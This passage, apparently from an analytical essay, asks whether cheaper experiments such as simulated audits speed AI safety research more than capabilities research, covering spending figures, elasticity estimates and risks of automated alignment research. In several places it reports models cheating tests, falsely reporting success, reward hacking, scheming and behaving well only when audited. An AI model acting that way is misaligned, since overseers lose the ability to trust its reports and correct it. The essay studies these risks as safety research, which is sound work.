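AI companies began spending heavily on environments in 2025. According to the news site ForkLog, OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion that year on human experts and training environments together, and $8 billion by 2030. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year.

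Estimates for 2026 are much higher. 许's *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* summarises a July discussion in which analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis put the leading companies' combined budgets for environment data well above $10 billion. They said the best programming tasks sold for more than $10,000 each.

Suppliers' revenues confirm that the market is large, though they don't show how much of the money goes to environments. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor, which sells training data and evaluations, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from developers of AI models. SemiAnalysis' *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* puts Mercor, Surge and Handshake each above $1 billion in annualised revenue, and several environment start-ups barely a year old at around $100 million. Those figures don't account for $10 billion.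 In-house work may explain part of the gap, since one founder told Barber and Denain that the AI companies were building more of their environments themselves.

Chinese companies buy training data too. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites an estimate that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data firms, but gives no separate figure for environments.

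According to Barber and Denain, most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, an imitation of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. A full Petri audit costs $110 to $220, about as much as one of the cheapest training tasks.

Even so, companies spend far more on computing than on environments. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

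Cheaper computing cuts capabilities researchers' costs by a larger share when tasks cost less to build. The start-up Mechanize estimates that a company spends about $2,400 on computing per task during training. If computing became ten times cheaper, the total cost of building and using a $200 task would fall nearly sixfold, from $2,600 to $440. For a $2,000 task, the total would fall by about half, from $4,400 to $2,240. Another estimate puts computing at between $10 and $1,000 per task, which would make the savings smaller.

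Building good environments also takes skilled labour, which limits how quickly capabilities researchers can use cheap computing. Barber and Denain found that suppliers struggled to produce more tasks without lowering quality. Experts were fairly easy to find but hard to manage, and graders needed many revisions before models stopped finding ways to cheat. One researcher complained of many useless environments built on hastily written, buggy copies of websites. Capabilities researchers are therefore short of skilled labour, much as Petri's users are when they write and revise scenarios.

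### Training models on safety tests

Safety researchers can reply that they too can train models on their tests. Companies trained language models on ratings of the models' behaviour before environments for mathematics and programming became common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, a model does much of the grading, using written principles.

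Simulated audits could supply many more situations for this kind of training. Sixty-four attempts at each of Petri's 170 default scenarios would produce 10,880 conversations. At 30 to 60 cents per short conversation, the total would be about $3,300 to $6,500, not including the cost of updating the model. Anyone with access to a model's weights could afford many rounds of this training. Researchers have begun to test whether AI agents can improve safety scores with little human help.

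Safe behaviour is harder to score than many capabilities. A program can check whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, but Petri's judge has to assess whether a long conversation shows deception or sycophancy. A model trained against that judge might learn to get better scores without becoming more honest, or to recognise audits and behave well only during them. Researchers would need separate scenarios and judges, kept out of training, to find out whether the model had improved.

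A model can also score better on safety tests simply because it is more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of many language models a single score for general ability, based on its capability benchmark results, and compared these scores with the models' safety results. Scores on many safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness and moral knowledge, were strongly correlated with general ability. The correlation was weaker for others, such as tests for social bias. Researchers who train models to do better on the strongly correlated tests may mostly be doing capabilities research.

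Some safety tools offer little help to capabilities researchers. The altered models in *AuditBench*, for example, would make poor starting points for a better product. A collection of transcripts in which agents sabotage code is useful for training monitors to catch sabotage. Making such tools cheaper is likely to help safety research more than capabilities research.

Tools for detecting reward hacking are harder to classify. Safety researchers want to stop the habit of cheating from spreading to other situations, while capabilities researchers want to stop it because a model that cheats on a task doesn't learn the skill the task was meant to teach. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment. A cheap, accurate detector would make models safer to use and let companies train on far more tasks.

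## The case that the number of experiments is not what holds safety back

Some researchers doubt that safety research would speed up much even if experiments were almost free. They think the field is short of sound judgement about what results mean, or of organisations that can check results and act on them. If they are right, making experiments a hundred times cheaper could lower the ratio s/c, because capabilities research might still speed up.

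### Research that is hard to check

One leading plan for making very advanced AI safe is to hand more and more of the research to AI agents. Each generation of agents would work with people to study the next generation and estimate the probability that it is scheming. If the estimate were low enough, the developers would put the new agents to work, including on assessing their own successors. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) argue that this could end in a confident and badly wrong safety assessment even if none of the agents sabotages the work.

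The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, have a clear test of success, while fuzzy tasks don't. People can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous tasks are fuzzy ones on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what an experiment on a weak, safe model implies about a powerful one, or combining many results into a single estimate of risk.

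Capabilities researchers face fewer tasks that are hard to evaluate because their results usually come with clear scores. Safety researchers want to know what a model will do when it is able to cause serious harm, but they can't safely put it in that position to find out. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes this as a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. The most direct test of a system is to release it and see what happens, but that could cause serious harm.

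Scientists in other fields have often misjudged the evidence and later corrected the mistake. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory. AI developers may not get the same chance, because they could rely on an overoptimistic assessment and deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

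### How errors get past reviewers

Agents trained on human approval learn to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice, so most of the mistakes that remain are ones reviewers miss. Suppose, with invented figures, a batch of research contains 90 obvious errors and 10 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of the obvious errors and 20 per cent of the subtle ones. They find about 88 errors and miss about 12. If training then removes nine tenths of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, they find about 11 and miss about 8. The work looks much better to reviewers because they find an eighth as many errors, but the number they miss has fallen by only a third. If cheap experiments let the agents produce a hundred times as much work, reviewers miss about 850 errors, even if they read all of it with the same care.

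Agents also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, and reviewers may not think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that saves a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", where the model under test can see the name. Future agents may support their conclusions with arguments that no person can follow. They may also invent their own measures of safety, and a flaw in one would affect every study that relied on it.

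Current agents produce a lot of bad work. On coding tasks with no solution, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29 per cent of attempts. Reviewers can still catch many such errors fairly easily, so these figures don't measure how much bad research gets through.

The volume of work is itself a problem for reviewers. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 agents writing 1,000 tokens a second would produce about 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand people reading full time could read about 10^8 words a day, so the agents would write about ten thousand times more than the people could read. This overstates the difficulty, since people supervise human colleagues without reading their every thought. But if reviewers read only summaries, they have to trust whatever wrote them. Lermen adds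 that people who watch a reliable automated process tend to stop checking it, and that false alarms make this worse.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that there will be too much AI-written research for humans to oversee long before the research becomes too difficult for experts to understand. It also argues that approving work without understanding it is meaningless. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that developers track how much oversight their automated research needs and how much their staff can provide, which would replace estimates like Lermen's with measurements.

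### Ten papers with one assumption

A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each present evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If the theory is wrong, the evidence in all ten papers is invalid.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the developers start with a 20 per cent chance that the model is scheming, which is odds of 1 to 4, and each paper's reassuring result is half as likely if the model is scheming as if it is not. Ten independent papers would divide the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and bring the chance down to about 0.02 per cent. Now let q be the probability that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming model would pass every test as easily as an honest one. After n papers, the odds of scheming are

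starting odds × [q + (1 − q)/2^n].

If q is 10 per cent, ten papers reduce the chance of scheming to 2.5 per cent, a hundred times the figure you get by treating them as independent. A thousand papers reduce it only to 2.4 per cent. Making experiments a hundred times cheaper would therefore make the developers almost no safer, even though a calculation that assumed independence would put the risk at practically zero.

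Experiments that test the shared theory reduce the risk far more. If they cut q to 1 per cent, the original ten papers are enough to bring the risk below 0.3 per cent. But it is hard to know which assumption to test. Two papers that use the same technique are easy to spot, but agents with the same weights and training data may share blind spots that nobody has noticed. Human reviewers share blind spots too. An agent could select a few key papers to make the evidence simpler to combine, but the assessment would then depend on that agent's judgement about which papers matter.

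### Organisations that can use the results

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that structural barriers hold automated safety research back more than any lack of intelligence in the models, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It rejects the assumption behind a few forecasters' prediction that most safety research will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The forecasters infer this from some AI developers' expectation that safety research will speed up as their models improve, since the models will do the research.

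On this view, making experiments a hundred times cheaper would mostly help organisations that already have the staff and procedures to use the results. It would do little for the rest, and 6 to 12 months is not long to build a new institution.

According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), AI researchers usually aim for a good average score, share only some of their materials after publication, and gain little from reporting a failure or breaking someone else's result. But a safety claim is about the worst case. A model that does something terrible in one conversation out of 10,000 can still have an excellent average, so several independent teams need to try to disprove the claim before anyone relies on it.

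Cheap experiments can even weaken these checks. In another position paper at ICML (2026), Michelle Vaccaro points out that researchers experimenting on AI agents can choose the model, wording and settings, and can redesign the study after seeing the outcome. Because repeating the experiment costs so little, these choices are easy to exploit and hard for others to detect. If each version of a study has a 5 per cent chance of producing a striking result by luck, a researcher who runs a hundred independent versions has a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. Vaccaro recommends that researchers register their plans before running the experiment, and that journals, conferences and funders make this standard practice.

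Part of the institutional shortage is a shortage of money, and cheap experiments relieve that part because a university group can afford to repeat another team's audit. But someone still has to want to do it, have access to the model, and be able to make a company respond to the result. *Automation collapse* similarly argues that if developers inside the companies use tests to validate AI-written safety methods, people will still have to do safety assurance much like what human-written methods need.

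### Scores, science and argument

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful, because the essay treats the shortage of judgement as severe in only one kind of research. It sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate the results. The classification implies that each kind would gain a different amount from cheap experiments:

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example from safety research | Likely effect of experiments a hundred times cheaper |
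|---|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | A score improves or it doesn't | Making a model cheat less often on tasks | Large, as long as the score is a good one |
| Normal science | By experiment, prediction and mathematics | Studying why training on insecure code makes a model misbehave elsewhere | Substantial, though people must still interpret the results |
| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Deciding which dangers a safety assessment should cover | Very small, except where a question becomes testable |

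Capabilities research has a lot of the first kind and some of the second. Carlsmith places much of today's safety research in the second, alongside biology and physics, where scientists have a good record of telling sound work from unsound. The record in conceptual research is much poorer, as the lasting disagreements in philosophy and politics show. Cheap experiments would therefore speed up much of safety research, but its conceptual part would lag.

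The classification depends on how people can check an idea, regardless of how much hard thinking went into it. General relativity was a great conceptual advance, but it counts as normal science because physicists could test its predictions. Researchers could once assess ideas about deceptive AI only by argument, but some of those ideas became testable when models improved.

The boundary is less clear than it looks in the table. One objection raised in the discussion of *Can we safely automate alignment research?* was that normal science requires conceptual work, such as noticing when an experiment is measuring the wrong thing. The reply was that biologists and physicists face the same difficulty and usually cope.

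Safety work that can be clearly scored is the easiest to hand to agents. Anthropic chose such problems for its trials of automated researchers partly because public benchmarks for them already existed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research, and it does not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

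### What experiments can do about bad judgement

Experiments can replace some of the judgement that is in short supply. No one can safely test whether a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people, would seize power if it could. But scientists often predict cases they haven't observed. Carlsmith compares this with being confident that Bob won't stab you if you hand him a knife, because you have known him for a long time. He accepts that the comparison is weaker for a system that can recognise a test and behave well until it ends. The history of the aether also supports the case for experiments, since a well-chosen one helped correct the judgement of a whole field.

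Capabilities researchers suffer from bad evaluation too. An agent that cheats on coding tasks can ruin their experiments, and one that flatters its users can lead a company to adopt a poor research plan. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to find better ways of checking AI work, and safety researchers could adopt what they find. This help has limits, because a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after relying on a faulty safety assessment. The better methods may also arrive only after companies have used agents to speed up the parts of capabilities research that are easy to score.

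Some people expect agents trained on easily scored tasks to become good at hard-to-score tasks too, since models already write well even though good writing has no clear test. Bowkis and colleagues answer that people judge writing reliably, so models could have learned it from direct feedback. Models' skill at writing is therefore poor evidence about how they will do on tasks that people judge badly.

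Cheap experiments could also improve the methods for checking research. One such method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question. Researchers can test it by choosing a question whose answer they know and seeing whether a judge who doesn't know the answer picks the right side. They can also plant subtle flaws in philosophical arguments and measure how many more a reader finds with AI help. Carlsmith suggests simulating a small civilisation, having AI systems forecast its future, and then running the simulation forward to check the forecasts.

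Bowkis and colleagues want similar experiments, including one in which one team hides errors in a body of research and another looks for them. They also propose training an agent to replace a large collection of papers with a few new studies. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the originals' conclusions, and its accuracy would show how much the replacements had preserved. Reviewers would have much less to read and fewer overlapping results to combine.

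Tests like these show how well a method works when somebody already knows the answer. Reviewers who find 95 per cent of planted errors may do much worse on errors that nobody thought to plant. Running a hundred times as many trials would only make the 95 per cent figure more precise. Debate has a further weakness as a check on safety assessments, because it breaks a claim into a chain of logical steps, while an assessment has to combine uncertain findings that may all be wrong for the same reason.

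## How much each kind of research depends on experiments

The three positions differ partly over how much more research a team gets done when it can run more experiments. Economists study this with a production function, a formula that calculates an activity's output from the amounts of its inputs. For research, the two main inputs are experiments and labour. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one can replace the other. Two economists have estimated it for AI companies, with contradictory results, but there is no comparable estimate for safety research.

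### Experiments and labour as inputs

Let E be the number of experiments, L the amount of labour, and F the research output that they produce together. A common formula is

F = [γE^r + (1 − γ)L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight on experiments, between 0 and 1, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. When σ is 1, the formula becomes F = E^γ × L^(1−γ). When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so a team with many experiments and few people gets little done. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, so a team can make up for a shortage of people by running more experiments, or for a shortage of experiments by designing each one more carefully.

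Suppose a team gives the two inputs equal weight and spends half its budget on each. Experiments then become ten times cheaper, and the team divides the same budget to get the most done.

| Elasticity | Share of budget spent on experiments afterwards | Number of experiments | Amount of labour | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 4.8 times as many | 1.5 times as much | 2.3 times as much |
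| 1 | 50% | 10 times as many | Unchanged | 3.2 times as much |
| 2 | 91% | 18 times as many | About a fifth as much | 5.5 times as much |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the team spends most of its savings on people, because it needs them to use the extra experiments. Even if experiments become free, its output can rise no more than fourfold, because spending the whole budget on labour would double the number of people, and unlimited experiments would double what each person achieved. At elasticities of 1 and 2, output has no upper limit.

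Hiring takes time, especially in a field short of trained people. If the team keeps the same staff and runs ten times as many experiments, its output rises 1.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, 3.2-fold at 1 and 4.3-fold at 2.

Progress doesn't speed up in proportion to research output, because people working at the same time may duplicate each other's work. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model this by making the speed of progress proportional to F^λ, where F is research output and λ is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a fivefold rise in output makes progress only about 2.2 times as fast. A low λ is one way to express the argument that much of safety research has to be done in sequence.

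### When the fields spend different shares on experiments

At an elasticity of 1, a team spends the same share of its budget on experiments whatever their price, and a tenfold fall in that price multiplies output by 10 to the power of that share. If safety research spends 20 per cent of its budget on experiments and capabilities research spends 70 per cent, safety output rises 1.6-fold and capabilities output fivefold, so s/c falls by about two thirds. If neither field could replace one input with the other, output would rise only 1.2-fold in safety and 2.7-fold in capabilities, and s/c would fall by a little over half.

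This comparison assumes that the price of experiments falls equally in both fields. Simulated users make an audit cheaper but don't lower the price of a training run near full size. If only safety experiments became ten times cheaper, s/c would rise 1.6-fold. At these shares, though, cutting the price of capabilities experiments by about half would be enough to cancel that gain.

### Two estimates from four companies

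Whitfill and Wu studied OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their data cover 27 firm-years, where a firm-year is one company in one year. They assumed that each company chooses the cheapest mix of computing and labour for the research it wants to do. The mix should then follow the prices:

ln(K_res/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant.

K_res is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and r is the price of computing. If computing halves in price relative to wages and companies respond by doubling their research compute per employee, σ is 1. If they leave research compute per employee unchanged, σ is 0.

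This version gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes computing and labour strong substitutes. If computing became half as expensive relative to labour, companies would use about six times as much of it per employee.

The second version replaces computing with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models. Its estimated elasticity is −0.10. Elasticity can't be negative in the theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that experiments and people are useful only in fixed proportions, so adding one without the other achieves nothing.

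The two versions differ because computing became cheaper while frontier experiments became more expensive. By Cottier and colleagues' figures, an experiment at a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training runs costs 2.4 times as much each year as the year before. Companies also spent a growing share of their money on computing. This suggests substitution if the input is computing, because they bought more of something that was getting cheaper. But if the input is frontier experiments, they spent more despite the rising price because they couldn't do without the experiments.

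Whitfill and Wu see advantages in both versions. The data for the first are somewhat better. But if the first were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the estimate, and it changed it greatly.

The first estimate also varies with the data and method. Using only data from 2020 onward reduced it to 1.49, and a different way of calculating the price of computing reduced it to 0.89, which is too close to 1 to tell substitutes from complements. Whitfill and Wu describe the 0.89 result as qualitatively similar to the original, which seems to understate the difference. The estimate for frontier experiments stayed between −0.77 and 0.13 in every version.

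Much of the data is rough. The headcounts include sales and product staff, and some of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The data also ends in 2024, and the companies have changed a lot since then. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in all of 2023, according to Josh You. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending more than that every week.

For comparison, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* cites an estimated elasticity of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. At that elasticity, the team in the first example would get 2.6 times as much done. Nobody knows whether AI research resembles manufacturing in this respect.

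### How far a small experiment can replace a large one

Whitfill and Wu define the number of near-frontier experiments as

E = x × K_res/K_train,

where K_train is the computing power used for training and x measures how far small experiments can stand in for frontier ones. If a company has a third as much research compute as training compute and has to test every idea at full size, x is 1 and the company can afford a third of an experiment. If it can learn the same thing from a model a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000 and it can afford 333.

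Cheaper chips do not raise E if a company uses them to expand its research and its largest training runs equally, because K_res/K_train stays the same. Simulation can raise x, which depends on both how much compute an experiment uses and how well it predicts the real result. When a simulated experiment gives the same information as the real one with a tenth of the compute, x rises tenfold and the company can run ten times as many useful experiments on the same chips, but x does not rise if the simulated results are misleading.

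The value of x probably differs between research questions. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the computing power behind 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible with no more computing power than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. About half would also have been possible with no more than eight H100s.

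Some of the most important ideas took little computation to test. The experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 operations, which an H100 running at 40 per cent of its rated 16-bit speed could do in 28 hours for about $70. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no operations to test, because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics. Some of these nine still required a large cluster, because they were designed to make many chips work together.

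These figures leave out failed attempts and most of the later checks that an idea holds in larger models. Among improvements that needed significant computing, the number of operations required rose about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the price of computing fell. If that trend continued to 2028, a typical improvement would need around 10^24 operations, which would cost about $1.8 million at today's H100 price.

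In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson reports research from the University of Chicago's XLab, which found that in capabilities research, the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing to find and validate. Experiments on a small proxy may reveal many useful ideas but still miss the ones that matter most at the frontier.

The predictive validity of an audit plays a similar role in safety research to x. Researchers studying an existing model don't need to extrapolate from a smaller one, but they still have to extrapolate from the simulation.

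A rising x could also remove a limit on capabilities research. If experiments and labour are complements, a company with millions of AI researchers would soon run out of experiments. In that case, Whitfill and Wu consider runaway progress fairly implausible without more computing power. A single jump in x would speed up research but leave the limit in place. But if AI systems kept getting better at learning from small experiments, x would keep rising and the limit would matter less and less.

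### How companies divide their research compute

Whitfill and Wu had no data on each company's research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training compute in 2024, and applied this 1:3 ratio to all four companies in every year. Because x is also fixed, E has the same value throughout the data. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make their estimate for frontier experiments badly wrong.

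Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, interpreted the $1 billion as one year's share of a cost that OpenAI was spreading over two years in its accounts. It therefore put research compute at $2 billion and the combined total at $5 billion. It estimated that the final training runs of the models OpenAI released, including GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, cost about $500 million, a tenth of the total.

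The remaining nine tenths went to experiments, synthetic data (training text written by models), unreleased models and other research. On this estimate, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on that work as on final training runs, compared with the one third implied by the 1:3 ratio. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates "training" from "research" in its accounts, and it may have counted many experiments as training. The spending figures came from investor documents that included projections for the last months of the year.

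A wrong ratio would not affect the elasticity if the true ratio had stayed constant, because the constant in the equation would absorb the error, but the ratio has probably changed. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the computing used to create Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Development took 6.85 million of the 8.34 million GPU-hours (hours of use of one AI chip), or 82 per cent. In Morrison's earlier study of pre-training, the share was about 50 per cent.

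Development's share of computing rose because developers now put models through more stages after pre-training, and each stage needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5 per cent of the computing for pre-training but more than 91 per cent for every post-training stage. Some post-training experiments serve safety as well as capabilities.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports a similar pattern at two Chinese companies that published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs accounted for 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. These are shares of spending, and experiments probably get fewer operations per dollar than final runs, because chips stand idle between experiments and while researchers fix bugs.

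The accounts are also consistent with the 70 per cent in the example. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $48 million on staff in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $183 million on compute and $72 million on staff in the first half of the year. Without the final runs, whose shares come from Denain and Wu, compute makes up about 70 per cent of the remaining cost at both companies. The true share for research may be higher, since the staff costs include people who do no research.

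### Missing data

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of the cost equals the percentage by which output rises when the company uses 1 per cent more of that input. If experiments make up 70 per cent of the cost, 1 per cent more experiments would raise output by 0.7 per cent. The elasticity of substitution determines how quickly that benefit shrinks or grows as the number of experiments increases.

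The paper models AI progress as a set of feedback loops, in which better AI systems help to develop still better ones. A shortage of inputs such as human labour, experimental compute, data or the computing power that runs AI agents could weaken the main loop. The paper describes findings on substitution by Whitfill and Wu, two of its own authors, as inconclusive. One reason is that economists don't know whether larger training runs increase the need for experimental compute.

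Cunningham and colleagues list what AI companies could publish to fill the gaps, such as their spending on each input and the growth of their research staff. They found no data on the share of research spending that goes to running AI agents. Even a rough measure of how much research speeds up as models improve was hard to obtain. They calculate that AI progress would start to sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on a common index of AI ability raised research productivity by 15 per cent. Anthropic engineers' estimates of their speed-up imply about 9 per cent per point, and are probably too high.

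The best way to measure how well labour and compute substitute for each other would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute and compare their progress. Ho and Whitfill also argue, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, that experiments would improve the evidence most. Cunningham and colleagues accept that such trials would be expensive. AI agents could replace some of the people, or companies could instead ask managers how much more progress their teams would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

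Few managers could guess accurately enough for the survey to distinguish between elasticities. With equal weights, doubling the number of researchers raises output by 33 per cent at an elasticity of 0.5, by 41 per cent at 1 and by 46 per cent at 2. Asking about a tenfold increase would spread the answers further apart, but managers have less experience of increases that large.

The growing use of AI agents makes it harder to separate labour from computing, because computing used to run agents replaces labour. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents did all the labour in both fields, making computing ten times cheaper would make both inputs ten times cheaper. The same budget would buy ten times the output in both safety and capabilities, whatever the elasticity, so s/c would not change.

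*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) focuses on this use of computing. A self-sustaining acceleration occurs in 49 per cent of its simulations, but Tadepalli deliberately leaves out the possibility that a shortage of experimental compute could prevent one. The results therefore don't show how much the odds would change if experiments were cheaper.

### How much computing safety studies use

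Some safety researchers report how much computing they used, and the amounts vary widely. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes a set of 81 training runs that took about 45 H100-hours, or about $1.40 a run at $2.50 an hour. *SAFER* (2025) examines reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Its experiments took about 435 hours on consumer graphics cards. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate computers, took 672 GPU-hours, plus 5,000 yuan (about $700) for access to commercial models.

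Studies that train many models need more computing time. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), each fine-tuning run of a small language model took 8 to 24 GPU-hours, but the experiments that the researchers added after review took about 4,200. *No Safe Dose* (2026) investigates how unsafe pictures in the training data affect image generators. The researchers trained 21 generators from scratch, and their original experiments took about 3,400 H100-hours, or $8,500 at the same price. Later experiments took another 2,900 hours on newer chips.

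Academic capabilities research can be fairly cheap too. *GameSmith* (2026), which trains models by having them play computer-generated games against themselves, took about 14,000 GPU-hours, or $35,000 at the H100 price. Developing Olmo 3 took almost 500 times as much. Most of the difference in computing may therefore be between single academic studies and developing whole models, rather than between safety and capabilities research.

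A handful of studies can't establish computing's typical share of research costs in either field, and the share depends heavily on researchers' pay. If *No Safe Dose* and *GameSmith* each took one researcher six months at $330,000 a year, the median that Cottier and colleagues used for company researchers, computing would make up 5 per cent of the cost of the original safety experiments and 18 per cent of the capabilities study's. At a fifth of that pay, which is closer to a doctoral student's, the shares would be about 20 and 51 per cent.

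Better data may come from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which asks authors how much computing each experiment took and whether the whole project needed more than the paper reports. The answers are often incomplete. In its answer, *ThinkSafe* (2026), a study of safety training for reasoning models, reports that all its experiments ran on two H100 GPUs and refers to a comparison of running times, but gives no total.

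Low spending also doesn't prove that safety researchers have little use for more computing. *SAFER* used small models because its team couldn't afford larger ones. An input's share of costs is a good guide to its value only when researchers can choose how to divide their budget. A university team with a fixed allowance of chips can't spend salary money on more of them, so extra experiments may be worth much more to it than its spending suggests.

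Until someone measures the elasticity for safety research, the best available test is to try different values. The following gains again assume that experiments become ten times cheaper in both fields, with 20 per cent of costs in experiments for safety and 70 per cent for capabilities:

| Elasticity in that field | Gain in safety output | Gain in capabilities output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | 2.7-fold |
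| 1 | 1.6-fold | 5.0-fold |
| 2.58 | 3.9-fold | 8.0-fold |

The elasticities could differ between the fields, so any safety gain in the table could be paired with any capabilities gain. Safety gains more than capabilities in only one of the nine combinations, where the elasticity is 2.58 for safety and 0 for capabilities. Even if capabilities researchers could not replace labour with experiments at all, safety researchers would need an elasticity of about 2 to gain as much. That would require large numbers of simulated audits to replace much of the human work in safety research, including some of the judgement that Bowkis and colleagues consider hardest to automate.

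## What cheaper testing did for aircraft, chips and cars

Nobody has measured how much more safety research gets done when experiments become cheap, but engineers in other fields have seen the cost of testing fall steeply. Aircraft designers got wind tunnels and later computer simulation, chip designers got chips they could reprogram at their desks, and car makers got simulated crashes. Cheaper tests changed how people worked in all three fields, but the main benefits were better performance and lower cost in aircraft, and faster development in chips. Car makers put much of their new testing capacity into safety, largely because outsiders tested their cars and published the results. These are favourable examples, since in some fields, such as drug discovery, more testing has not brought more results.

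### Wind tunnels and the problem of scale

Wilbur and Orville Wright built a wind tunnel in the autumn of 1901, after their second glider produced only about a third of the lift they had expected from published tables. The tunnel was a wooden box about six feet long with a fan at one end. They tested up to 200 small metal wings in it over about two months, which would have been impossible if each shape had needed its own glider. They used the results to design their 1902 glider, which flew well, and their powered aircraft of 1903.

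Walter Vincenti, an aeronautical engineer and historian, calls this method parameter variation in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). Engineers systematically change the features of a design, measure what happens, and collect the results for other designers to use. The method works even without a theory that predicts the outcome. Petri's users do much the same when they change a scenario one feature at a time.

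Predicting the behaviour of a full-size wing from a small one takes something more, which is a rule for scaling up. At speeds well below that of sound, the rule depends on the Reynolds number:

Re = ρVL/μ.

Here ρ is the density of the air, V its speed, L the width of the wing from front to back, and μ the air's viscosity, or resistance to flowing. The Reynolds number is a measure of the air's momentum relative to its internal friction. If a model and a full-size wing have the same shape, meet the air at the same angle and have the same Reynolds number, the equations of fluid motion give the same pattern of flow around both. An engineer can then measure the lift on the model and calculate the lift on the aircraft.

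A small model in ordinary air has too low a Reynolds number. The following figures are for a wing two metres wide and a model one twentieth of the size:

| Wing | Air speed | Air pressure | Reynolds number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-size | 50 metres a second | 1 atmosphere | 6.8 million |
| Model | 50 metres a second | 1 atmosphere | 0.34 million |
| Model | 1,000 metres a second | 1 atmosphere | 6.8 million |
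| Model | 50 metres a second | 20 atmospheres | 6.8 million |

Blowing the air 20 times faster gives the right Reynolds number, but the air would then be moving at almost three times the speed of sound and would behave quite differently. Compressing the air works much better, because at 20 atmospheres it is about 20 times as dense, while its viscosity hardly changes.

The mismatch misled designers before they found a way around it. Small, slow tunnels made thin, strongly curved wings look better than thick ones, and most aircraft had thin wings at the start of the First World War. In 1917, tests in a larger tunnel at Göttingen in Germany showed that thick wings could perform very well, and Fokker used them on its fighters. In the error formula b² + σ²/n, the early tunnels had a large b, so more tests in them would have reduced only σ²/n and made designers more confident of the wrong answer.

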